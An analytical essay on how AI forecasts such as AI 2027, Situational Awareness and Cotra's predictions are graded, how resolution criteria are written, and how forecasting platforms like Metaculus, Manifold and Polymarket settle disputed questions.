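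Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026). Some of the rise probably reflected real progress in AI. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead had already reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) that coding agents were improving faster than they expected.

But the list of predictions had also changed. The authors dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions, saying only that they were old. They split their single estimate of uplift into two, one for public models and one for models that companies keep in-house. They also left out the leading Chinese company's compute because they had too little data. The dropped predictions included one of the worst results, on SWE-bench Verified, and some of the better ones, on compute, so the net effect isn't obvious. Grading the original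 15 predictions alongside the new list would have shown how much of the rise came from faster progress.

In the August post, the authors also made their new forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. Their earlier material had implied that the forecasts allowed for other slowdowns, such as government intervention, but some authors had been assuming there would be none. They think a conditional forecast is more informative. It will also be harder to grade, because if a milestone arrives late, someone will have to judge whether a deliberate slowdown delayed it, and by how long.

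The assessment changed again in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. In August, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The estimate covers only one company, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up from 1.3-fold to threefold. But AI speeding up AI research drives the scenario's plot, so a grader could reasonably give it more weight than everything else combined.

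| When | Choice behind the result | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, outside reader | Parallel attempts count, delay in calendar time | Weeks late |
| October 2025, commenter | Same scores, growth per month | 33% too slow |
| February 2026, authors | Average by category | 58–66% of predicted pace |
| February 2026, authors | Average of single predictions | 75% (mean) or 84% (median) |
| August 2026, authors | Older items dropped, uplift split in two | 70–90% |
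| November 2026, authors | Speed-up due to AI only | Five months ahead |

All of these gradings treat the scenario as the forecast. *AI 2027* has since added a note that 2027 was the modal year, the single most likely one, and that the median forecasts behind it were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that coder would arrive in early 2028, so progress could be well behind the scenario and still about two years ahead of Lifland's median.

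A scenario built by choosing the most likely next step each time tends to predict events too early, because a step can be only a little quicker than expected but far slower, and the delays add up. A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* compared this to an image in which each pixel has a 51% chance of being black. The most likely image is completely black, but almost every image produced this way is about half white.

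### Choosing what a claim meant

Many of the scenario's claims have no number, and AI Futures Project judged most of these to be on pace, often by grading the spirit of the claim. For example, the scenario had coding agents taking instructions through the workplace apps Slack and Teams. AI Futures Project didn't think this had happened much, but counted the idea as right because agents were working more independently. A reader asked how the group could mark claims about Agent-1, the scenario's fictional model, as mostly correct when its own graph seemed to give Agent-1 a far longer time horizon than any real model had reached.

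The maintainer of a public scorecard for *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay of June 2024, follows a stricter rule. Where the essay is ambiguous, the maintainer grades what a careful reader in 2024 would have understood rather than the most defensible reading in hindsight. At the two-year mark, the scorecard listed three predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade.

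The one "wrong" verdict depended on how broadly the maintainer read the prediction. Aschenbrenner had predicted that open-source AI would fade and leave American companies with a lasting advantage, but by mid-2026 open models were only about three to six months behind. On a narrow reading he was right, since the best models were still proprietary. The maintainer chose the broad reading because the essay's policy advice depends on it. When a commenter called the prediction a miss but not a clear one, the maintainer conceded that saying open source didn't fade is different from saying there is no lasting advantage. The verdict will change back to "open" if the gap exceeds about 18 months for two generations of models in a row, which is a demanding condition but one that critics can see in advance.

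The scorecard's count of eight omits AI revenue, which the maintainer thought was well below the essay's figure of roughly $100 billion a year. Counting it as a miss would have doubled the number of wrong predictions. But by July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached an annualised $100 billion, so if the claim covers both companies combined, it would have counted as a miss for only weeks.

In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones, which implies about five successes in total. Cotra delegated much of the grading to two AI models, Fable and Sol. The August review in Planned Obsolescence (2026) found two fairly clear successes. AI had finished a Pokémon game at about the level of a ten-year-old and had solved the hardest problem in the 2026 International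 Mathematical Olympiad.

Beyond those two, the count depends on the grader. Cotra thought AI could probably make the simpler visual novel. The prediction about writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics or computer science venue was "beaten in spirit", because AI had proved enough new results, though several people doubted that it could explain them well enough to write the paper. With these two, the total is four. Fable also rated it likely that AI had organised a child's birthday party somewhere without anyone documenting it, and at first it accepted a four-minute film. Counting the party and the film would bring the total to six, already above the number expected for the whole year. Sol disagreed about the party, and when Cotra asked for the best examples of films, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming.

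Two AI graders are useful here mainly because their disagreements show which items depend on interpretation. Cotra still decided whom to believe, so the scoring still involved a human choice.

### Credit for being nearly right

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the following year, and its authors grade them in the next edition. They count 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among the 69 predictions since 2018. A partial is a prediction that got the direction right but failed a specific condition, such as the size of an event or the company involved. The score is 48% if only full hits count, or 57% if a partial earns half a point.

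Half a point for a partial hit is a convention, and graders could choose another value. In mid-2026, when 59 predictions had been graded, the audit page reported a score of 59% with half credit, while State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) reported 66% "with partial credit" for the same set. The higher figure matches (31 + 8)/59, which counts each of the 8 partial hits as a full hit.

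The latest batch's score depends especially heavily on how graders count partials. With two hits, five partials and three misses, it scores 20%, 45% or 70% depending on whether a partial gets no credit, half credit or full credit. The previous year's batch, with five hits and two partials, scores 50%, 60% or 70%. The year-on-year drop is therefore 30 points, 15 points or zero, depending on the credit given.

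The forecasters never edit a prediction after publishing it, and they print a reason beside each verdict. They advise readers to treat partial credit "with appropriate suspicion" because they are grading their own forecasts. They also enforce their deadlines strictly. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They marked this as a miss in 2019, though by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls.

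### Ray Kurzweil's marks and other people's

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a long list of predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and he and independent volunteers later graded them. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he judged 89 of 108 predictions "entirely correct" and another 13 "essentially" correct, a success rate of 94%. In another count, he judged 127 of 147 correct, or 86%.

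In *Assessing Kurzweil*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong describes recruiting volunteers to check Kurzweil's predictions. He divided the predictions into 172 statements and gave them to each volunteer in a different random order, so that people who stopped early would not all have graded the same part of the book. Eighteen people signed up and nine did the work. They rated 42% of the statements true and 46% false. A second group rated 30% true and 57% false.

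Graders disagree partly about what the words mean. One reader pointed out that "X is Y" can mean that X is always Y, usually Y, or Y at least once. Another thought automated phone menus satisfied a prediction about machines handling routine business transactions, but someone else objected that a system listening for the word "one" is not using natural language. How graders split the text also changes the score, because a paragraph with one error is a single miss if graded whole, but may be four hits and a miss if graded sentence by sentence.

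The volunteers' lower marks are still respectable for predictions made ten years ahead. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) found Kurzweil's forecasts surprisingly good and his self-assessment very inaccurate.

Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did much worse. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), Armstrong collected 3,078 ratings of 105 statements from 34 volunteers, and more than half were strongly negative. He also published the average and spread of the ratings for each statement, so readers can distinguish the predictions that nearly everyone rejected from those the graders disagreed about.

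### Which predictions get graded

Graders first have to choose which predictions to score. Todd (October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it too. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly overestimated it, and only slightly.

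AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which grades "the loudest public predictions about AI", gives the opposite impression. By August 2026, it had settled five predictions and found one of them true. The four misses include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five predictions are too few to establish a trend, and loud predictions are likely to be extreme. Even so, AI Futures Project rated its own statement that AIs in 2025 "function more like employees" as fairly accurate, which is hard to reconcile with marking Altman's as a miss.

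Todd scored his formal forecasts separately from looser statements in an earlier article. Three of the formal forecasts fell within the range he had given, and two were much too slow. About three of the informal ones were on track, and three or four were too slow. Counting anything within the range as correct is normal, but it rewards wide ranges, so the width of the ranges matters as much as the number of forecasts counted correct.

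A question can also be scored after its graders seem to have dropped it. AI Digest had planned to cancel its survey question on CBRN risk, but the research group Epoch AI counts it as a yes in the final results because GPT-5.2 seemed to have met OpenAI's old standard. The yes gave the median forecast of 30% a Brier score of 0.49, whereas cancelling the question would have brought no penalty.

Graders favour concrete claims because they can check them. *Situational Awareness* is largely a strategic argument that the United States should lock down its AI laboratories and that a government project is coming. The scorecard's maintainer acknowledges that any such exercise favours numbers over strategic claims that may matter more. The *AI 2027* grading has the same bias, since its 15 numbers provide little evidence about whether advanced AI would deceive its developers, a question central to the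 scenario.

The bias may also overstate AI progress. Planned Obsolescence notes that Cotra chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI systems. Cotra estimated that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. The clearest gains were in mathematics, where a checker can confirm an answer, but AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

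### Conclusions that survive regrading

Graders can handle these choices by regrading a forecast under every defensible combination and keeping only the conclusions that hold under all of them. Kurzweil's self-assessment fails this test. Even with credit for every statement that the more lenient volunteers did not call false, he would score 54%, and the lowest score he gave himself was 86%.

The finding that forecasters underestimated AI revenue holds up. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI checked whether an outdated starting figure in the survey explained the gap. Correcting it and assuming the fastest growth that respondents commonly used would have raised the forecast only to $19.2 billion. *AI 2027* also underestimated revenue, predicting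 that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Some forecasts underestimated progress in mathematics, but not all did. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. But the survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%.

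Every overall average for *AI 2027* puts progress at no less than half the scenario's pace but below its full pace. It is therefore safe to conclude that progress through mid-2026 was somewhat slower than the scenario, but not that it ran at 65% of the scenario's pace. Whether that makes *AI 2027* a good forecast depends on how it compares with rival forecasts. *Checking in on AI-2027* reports finding none for the same benchmarks and dates, and expresses a wish that someone had written an equally detailed scenario with slower progress.

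## Writing resolution criteria before the outcome is known

Most of the arguments over past forecasts were about choices that could have been made in advance, such as whether parallel attempts count. The 2026 State of AI Report has left room for another such argument. The last of its nine predictions for the coming year is "AGI 2027", meaning that artificial general intelligence will arrive in 2027. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Korean for "Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), points out that the prediction comes without a definition. Its authors grade a prediction with several conditions on all of them, but that rule doesn't help when a prediction has no conditions. Next autumn they will have to decide what they meant after seeing a year of AI news.

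### The parts of a criterion

A complete criterion specifies the event, the measure, the benchmark version, the permitted harness and cost, the deadline, the resolution source, a fallback source, the judge, and a rule for unforeseen cases.

Few real questions have all nine, but one from LEAP comes close. LEAP is a survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks several hundred AI experts for forecasts, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) prints the questions in full. This one asked for the highest score that any AI model would reach on FrontierMath by each of three dates, the last being 1 January 2031. Only the problems in the benchmark as of April 2025 count, which excludes a harder tier that Epoch AI, its developer, was then adding. Epoch AI's reported results determine the answer. If Epoch AI changes the older problems, the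 institute will try to commission a test on the original set. If nobody reports a score in the final year, perhaps because models have passed 90% and testers have lost interest, the institute will decide the answer with advice from at least three outside experts.

The institute may well need that last rule now that AI has passed 90%, though it may have seemed a formality when the best score was 19%. The question still has gaps. It sets no limit on cost or the number of attempts. It also allows the institute to adjust or disqualify a score if the problems leaked into a model's training data, but doesn't specify how large an adjustment to make.

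### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts check whether a question is clear by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every future fact but not what the questioner had in mind. The question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without first asking what any of its words meant.

*Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) describes a bet with ambiguous resolution criteria. In 2016, two people bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly from a cultured animal product for less than $100. A clairvoyant who could list every such meal ever served would still need to ask whether a company's test kitchen counts as a restaurant. It was also unclear whether a restaurant would count if it sold the dish regularly for a while and then stopped. The bettors brought in an arbiter, who remained unsure even after deciding.

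A question can pass the test and still be impossible to settle, because real judges aren't clairvoyant. "Will any company have an unreleased model that can do this by June?" has a definite answer, but outsiders may never learn it. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* advises writers to name the document or announcement that would prove the event happened. A question can also pass by leaving the difficult judgment to one person. The Metaculus question about the image bet, for example, depended on whether Edwin Chen was satisfied.

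People may also misread a careful definition. For a 2025 survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute defined a threefold acceleration of AI progress in detail, but METR (2025) still saw signs that some participants had understood it differently.

### A worked example

"AI will match software engineers by 2028" fails the test because it doesn't specify which AI, which engineers or which tasks, and "by 2028" could mean by the start of that year or the end. The table shows one way to turn this forecast into a full criterion.

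| Part | Clause | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Event | One AI system on public sale completes programming tasks without human help about as often as experienced engineers do | Unreleased models, engineers assisted by AI, a different system for each kind of task |
| Measure | 200 tasks from companies' real work, each taking an engineer one to five days. Reviewers accept or reject the code without knowing who wrote it. The AI's acceptance rate is at most 5 points below the engineers' | Competition puzzles, and code that passes automatic tests but that no company would use |
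| Version | An independent laboratory chooses the tasks, keeps them secret and changes none after 1 January 2027 | Training on the tasks, or swapping in easier ones |
| Harness and cost | One attempt per task, with the engineers' own tools, for no more than an engineer's pay for that task | Picking the best of many attempts, or spending a fortune on each task |
| Deadline | The system is on sale by 31 December 2027, and the test is complete by 30 June 2028 | Systems released during 2028, and a "no" caused only by slow testing |
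| Resolution source | The laboratory's published report, which the question's sponsors pay for in advance | Developers' announcements, and a test that nobody gets round to running |
| Fallback source | A second named laboratory runs the same tasks if the first cannot | Losing the question because one organisation closes |
| Judge | Three engineers, named at the start, with no money at stake | Forecasters grading themselves |
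| Unforeseen cases | The judges ask whether a company could give AI the programming work it now gives an engineer, and cancel the question if that doesn't settle it | Winning or losing on a technicality |

The five-point margin allows for chance differences in scores. Suppose the reviewers accept 70% of the engineers' work. Without a margin, an equally good AI system would fail about half the time. With the margin, it passes about 86% of the time, if the two sets of results are independent. A system whose true acceptance rate is ten points lower passes about 15% of the time. A larger test would reduce both kinds of error, but engineers would need 600 days to complete even 200 tasks averaging three days each.

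The criterion also leaves out much of what engineers do, such as working out what a customer needs or deciding what not to build. Someone who took the original claim to cover the whole job could reasonably object that meeting the criterion would not show that AI had matched engineers.

### What a forecast on the question measures

Let E be the thing people care about, here that AI really does match software engineers. A forecast on the question measures the probability of a yes, which is related to E as follows:

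P(yes) = P(E) · P(yes | E) + P(not E) · P(yes | not E)

P(yes | E) is the probability that the question resolves yes if E is true, and P(yes | not E) is the probability that it resolves yes if E is false. Suppose a forecaster thinks E is 60% likely and puts P(yes | E) at 0.8 and P(yes | not E) at 0.1. Then P(yes) is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52, so the question should trade at 0.52 on a prediction market.

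A forecaster who is 84% sure of E but trusts the test less, with conditional probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, also arrives at 0.52. A reader who sees only the two forecasts can't tell that the forecasters disagree a good deal about AI.

If the conditional probabilities are known, here 0.8 and 0.1, a reader can calculate P(E) from the forecast of 0.52 as (0.52 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.6. The difference between the conditional probabilities, 0.7, measures how informative the question is about E. A ten-point change in a forecaster's belief about E moves the forecast by seven points. If the difference were zero, the forecast would contain no information about E.

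The same numbers can be used to calculate how much to conclude from the result. After a yes, the probability that AI has matched engineers rises from 60% to 0.48/0.52, or about 92%. After a no, it falls only to 0.12/0.48, or 25%, because the question can resolve no even if AI has matched engineers.

*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* defines a crash as at least two of three events at leading AI companies, such as Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue falling below $8.5 billion. Remmelt, who is betting on a crash, thinks he has roughly a one in four chance of winning. Marcus (not Gary Marcus), who is betting against him, puts it at about 4%. He thinks most of that chance comes from oddities such as a company collapsing through fraud, which could meet the criteria without the crash the bet is about.

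### The letter and the intent

Narrow criteria are easy to settle but may not match what people care about. Gil gives the example of a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one in time, but the contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. The department refused to comment, so the market resolved no.

Another market that Gil cites was on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week, measured by the change in his account's total. During a livestream, someone paid him a couple of hundred dollars and promised more if he deleted tweets, which he did. At least one trader made $30,000, and at least one lost $15,000. A developer who trains a model on the benchmark named in a forecast question can similarly distort the result, even without meaning to cheat anyone.

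This problem now affects several forecast questions because of a reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) attributes the proof to an Anthropic employee using an AI tool. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In 2025, the LEAP survey asked whether AI would solve or substantially assist in solving one of these problems by the end of 2027, 2030 or 2040. The median expert gave a 60% chance for 2040.

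The answer to LEAP's question, in the ordinary sense of its words, became yes in November 2026. But the question resolves to no without credible reports by the Clay Institute that a solution has been found. According to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the institute awards a prize only after publication in a refereed journal or similar outlet, a wait of at least two years, and broad acceptance by mathematicians. If LEAP's judges wait for that process to finish, they can't answer yes before late 2028, so the 2027 question will resolve to no.

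They may not have to wait. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, called the announcement of a formally verified proof "a moment of enormous historic significance". A generous judge could accept that as the credible report, but a strict one could object that the institute has welcomed an announcement and not yet accepted a solution, since the same statement refers to a "required state of rigorous human understanding" still to come. A majority of five mathematicians would then have to agree that AI's contribution was original and important, and that the proof was unlikely to have been possible without it.

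Other questions about the same achievement may resolve differently:

- Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI system "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so its judges must decide how much the employee did.
- Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* has separate answers for an AI model and for human-AI collaboration, and also requires publication in a prestigious journal.
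- Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* depends on which company came first. Its deadline can move if an OpenAI proof is public but still unchecked, a sensible precaution that the other two could have used.

LEAP's choice of source was reasonable in 2025, when the only solved problem had gone through years of human checking. A clause accepting a computer-checked proof would have prevented the difficulty. The original question about weakly general AI has a similar weakness because its criteria rely on a contest that is no longer held.

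### The Marcus and Brundage bet

Broad criteria are closer to what people care about, but they give the judge more freedom. Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage used broad criteria in their bet of 30 December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot twists of a new film and knowing when to laugh, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and producing "Pulitzer-caliber" books and "Nobel-caliber" discoveries with little or no human involvement.

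Marcus staked $2,000 and Brundage $20,000. At those odds, Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even on an ordinary bet. But both men promised to donate their stakes to charity whoever wins, so the result decides only who chooses the charities. Soon afterwards, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

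A panel chosen by mutual agreement will decide, with "broad discretion" and months to consult anyone it likes. The two men wanted to know what was technically feasible, so a task doesn't fail merely because nobody has tried it. The judges may therefore have to estimate what a project that never took place would have achieved. The two men suggested a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. They also ruled out using ten completely separate systems but allowed some tailoring to each task, and left the judges to decide how much tailoring is too much.

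They later tightened two of the tasks. Obituaries must now match those in *The New York Times* for length and quality. The mathematics task originally required AI to convert arbitrary published proofs into a form a computer can check. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, they limited it to proofs that rely on results already in formal libraries, or that need only a small amount of further reading (up to N pages, with N still to be announced).

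To pass, an AI must succeed on all 20 papers. A system that gets each paper right 95% of the time would pass only about 36% of the time, so the amendment made the papers easier but set a very strict standard. The judges still make the final decision under this standard.

Scott Alexander thought the terms favored Marcus too much. In a comment reproduced on the wiki page *Miles Brundage*, he worried that AI might make a Nobel-quality discovery but fall short of a Pulitzer-quality book, and that Marcus could then claim victory over the optimists. The scoring partly supports this concern. Marcus and Brundage describe six of the tasks as ones that ordinary adults or experts can do and four as near the limit of human ability. If AI completed all six and made the discovery, the total would be seven and Brundage would lose. To win, Brundage would also need AI to write the book or the screenplay,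 or to complete the mathematics task.

The bet leaves much to the panel's judgment. For example, a panel could count or reject the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without departing from the task's wording, because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, the task asks for discoveries in the plural, and an employee was involved. The two men also named no judges when they published the bet. Because both must agree on the panel, either can object to someone who seems likely to read a task in the other's favor.

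### The Forecasting Research Institute's scenario question

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to make a broad question scorable by having a future vote decide the answer. Its first LEAP survey described three possible levels of AI ability at the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. With moderate progress, it could do almost all of those that take up to five days. With rapid progress, no human freelancer could outperform it, and a single AI agent could write a prize-worthy novel, turn it into a film and negotiate the contracts. An ability counts only if using AI for it costs no more than a professional's salary and, typically, if AI is at least as reliable as professionals were in 2025.

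Each description combines many abilities, and AI may well achieve some and not others. The institute therefore plans to ask its panel in December 2030 which scenario fits best. In 2025, it asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. Murphy and colleagues initially reported this as a 23% chance that the world would be closest to the rapid scenario, and the institute's announcement called it a 23% chance of that scenario.

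Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected that the best match among three descriptions may still be a poor match, so a vote for "rapid" wouldn't mean that AI was writing prize-worthy novels. The more serious objection was that the experts had predicted a share of votes rather than a probability. One commenter noted that a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

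An expert's forecast of the share of a panel that will vote "rapid" can differ considerably from the expert's probability of rapid progress. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 20% likely, that 85% of the panel would vote "rapid" if it happened, and that 10% would do so even if it didn't. The expected share is 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 25%. If the expert gives the most likely share instead, the answer is 10%, because the expert thinks rapid progress probably won't happen.

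The critics were right about the wording, and the institute corrected both the paper and the announcement, which now give 23% as the expected share of panelists. The correction doesn't fully repair the result, because some respondents may have read the question as the institute first reported it and given their own probability of rapid progress. The institute dropped another LEAP question, on AI tutoring in schools, because of "substantial misinterpretation".

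The institute had a good reason for the awkward design, since comparing forecasts with a later vote allows it to reward accuracy and encourages people to answer truthfully. Asking separately for each expert's own probability would have kept that benefit and avoided most of the confusion. The institute stated in advance that it would never resolve a different question, about whether AI's impact by 2040 would resemble that of credit cards, electricity or agriculture, because the subject was "inherently subjective".

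### Several criteria, blind judges and advance commitments

Question writers can reduce the trade-off by asking forecasters about several criteria at once. Gil recommends this because a set of precise questions can cover a broad idea better than any one of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows how much forecasts depend on the criterion. One question defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts' median forecast for when a majority of the panel would agree that such a system exists was 2050. Their median for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2030.

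Superforecasters gave 2047 and 2028 for the same two questions. Changing the criterion moved the date by about twenty years, while changing the group of forecasters moved it by two or three. The criterion is therefore more important to include when quoting an AI timeline than the group that made the forecast.

The 2050 figure applies only if the majority agrees before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. A footnote to the same article describes AGI as beating "the top human performance", a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

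Forecasters have limited time, and Gil warns that if they are asked several questions, they may skip some or give each one less thought. Asking several questions also brings back analytic flexibility, because a commentator can later quote whichever question had the result they prefer. Writers can prevent this by deciding beforehand how much weight each question will have.

Blind judging suits criteria that depend on quality. To test for a Pulitzer-calibre book, organisers could mix AI-written books with recent human contenders, remove the names, and ask judges which ones meet the standard. They should also publish how often the judges agreed, corrected for chance. Suppose two judges each pass eight of the ten tasks in the Marcus and Brundage bet, and give the same verdict on eight. If each judge had chosen eight tasks to pass at random, they would agree on 68% of the tasks on average (0.8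 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

That is modest agreement, and the disagreements could change who wins. Each judge has AI reaching the required eight tasks, but only seven tasks were passed by both. If a task counts only when both judges pass it, Marcus wins. Low agreement is a clear warning that the verdict depends on who is judging. Even high agreement wouldn't prove the judges right, since they might share a misreading.

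People who disagree can also state in advance how a yes or a no would change their beliefs. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an exercise that brought together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about how much danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. Suppose a sceptic in such an exercise gives a 10% chance that AI will replace most software engineers by 2035, would raise this to 30% if the 2027 question resolved yes, and thinks a yes is 20% likely. To be consistent, the sceptic must then drop to 5% after a no, because 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10. A sceptic who plans to stay at 10% after a no has made an arithmetic mistake or doesn't intend to move to 30% after a yes.

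Such a commitment works even with an imperfect criterion, since each person can allow for its faults when choosing the numbers. Marcus and Brundage made a partial commitment. They agreed that success on eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general, but they didn't specify what success on six or seven would mean.

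## How forecasting platforms settle questions and disputes

Even a question with good criteria needs someone to apply them, and the large forecasting platforms assign that job differently. On Metaculus, where forecasters compete for points and sometimes prize money, the staff decide. On Manifold, which uses play money called mana, the person who wrote the question decides. On Polymarket, where traders use cryptocurrency, holders of a separate crypto token vote on disputed outcomes. Kalshi, an exchange supervised by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), interprets its own contracts.

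On the three markets, a "yes" share normally pays $1, or the equivalent in mana, if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 30 cents therefore implies a probability of about 30%. Whoever decides the outcome also decides which traders get paid.

### Metaculus and its staff

Any logged-in user can propose a question to Metaculus, and moderators select and edit the best ones. Metaculus' *Question Writing* tells moderators to reject any question that would take staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it is important. It also bars authors from deciding their own questions. The old question on weakly general AI gives its author a vote on disputed cases, which that rule would forbid today.

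Staff may clarify a question after it opens, but they must consider whether this is fair to people who have already forecast. They are most willing to when the question is new, when its criteria conflict, or when they can fill a gap without changing the meaning much. If a resolution source disappears, they look for a "functional equivalent" unless the question forbids one. Under that policy, AI Digest might have kept its CBRN question open when OpenAI replaced its framework.

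Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question. Besides yes, no or a value, they can choose "ambiguous", when nobody can establish what happened, or "annulled", when the facts are clear but the question doesn't cover them. Both cancel the question, and forecasts on it don't count. For the few questions that might rank in the top 1% for impact, Metaculus can try to avoid cancellation by naming a Resolution Council, a person or group with authority to find the best-fitting answer.

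A forecaster who disagrees with how Metaculus resolved a question can tag the administrators, who sometimes reverse a mistake. They demand stronger evidence if nobody raised the problem while the question was open, which gives people a reason to report vague wording before they know whom it will hurt. Forecasters can't appeal to anyone outside Metaculus, because the competition rules let it decide every resolution "at its sole discretion". The staff don't bet against forecasters, so they have little to gain from either answer, but forecasters can lose points or part of a prize if the staff interpret a question differently than they did.

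### Manifold and its creators

On Manifold, the creator of a question can reword it while people are trading, decides the answer, and may bet on it. Moderators are the main check. According to Manifold's guidance, they can overturn a resolution that is blatantly wrong, meaning that everyone agrees it contradicts the criteria. If the creator's reading can be defended, "even if poorly", moderators can comment but must let the resolution stand.

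The guidance is surprisingly lenient towards creators who gain a lot from resolving an ambiguous market. The first time, they get the benefit of the doubt and a warning, unless the fraud is very obvious. After a second offence, moderators cancel or correct the resolution and report the creator for a possible fine or ban. A creator with a large position could therefore choose the profitable reading of a vague question once and keep the winnings, at the expense of traders on the other side.

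When the creator of a Manifold market has stopped using the site and the answer is unclear, three moderators can settle the market only if they all agree. Otherwise they resolve it "N/A", which annuls it.

A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* agreed that the average Manifold market is far too vague, but thought many people would never ask their questions if they had to write them to Metaculus' standard. The commenter also noted that Metaculus sometimes resolves a question against the obvious answer because of what most people would call a technicality.

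### Polymarket and the token vote

On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the market resolves that way and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. An objector has to post an equal bond. The first objection only restarts the process with a new proposal. A second objection sends the question to UMA, a separate system whose token holders debate the evidence for a day or two and then vote over about two more days.

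*How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* (Shepstone, 2026) reports that about 98.5% of markets settle without a vote. In a vote, each token counts as one vote, and people who vote against the majority can lose some of their tokens. This rewards voters for predicting how others will vote, which gives them a good reason to tell the truth when the facts are plain. When a question is ambiguous, however, voters will look for a signal that everyone else is likely to follow.

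Polymarket often supplies that signal by issuing a clarification. Its rules prohibit clarifications that change "the fundamental intent of the question", but a clarification can easily decide a market. Polymarket Guide reports that when traders disagreed over whether Mike Waltz's resignation counted as a cabinet departure, Polymarket counted only positions listed on the White House's website, which excluded him. UMA's *What are prediction market clarifications* acknowledges that a clarification about a TikTok ban changed how voters interpreted the market. Shepstone cites an analysis that found no case of UMA voters overturning a clarification.

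The more familiar worry is that someone could buy enough UMA tokens to control the vote. In early 2026, all UMA tokens in circulation were worth about $44 million, so half would have cost roughly $22 million, while Polymarket held about $330 million of traders' money. A voting majority could cost more than that, because buying so many tokens would raise their price, or less, because not every holder votes.

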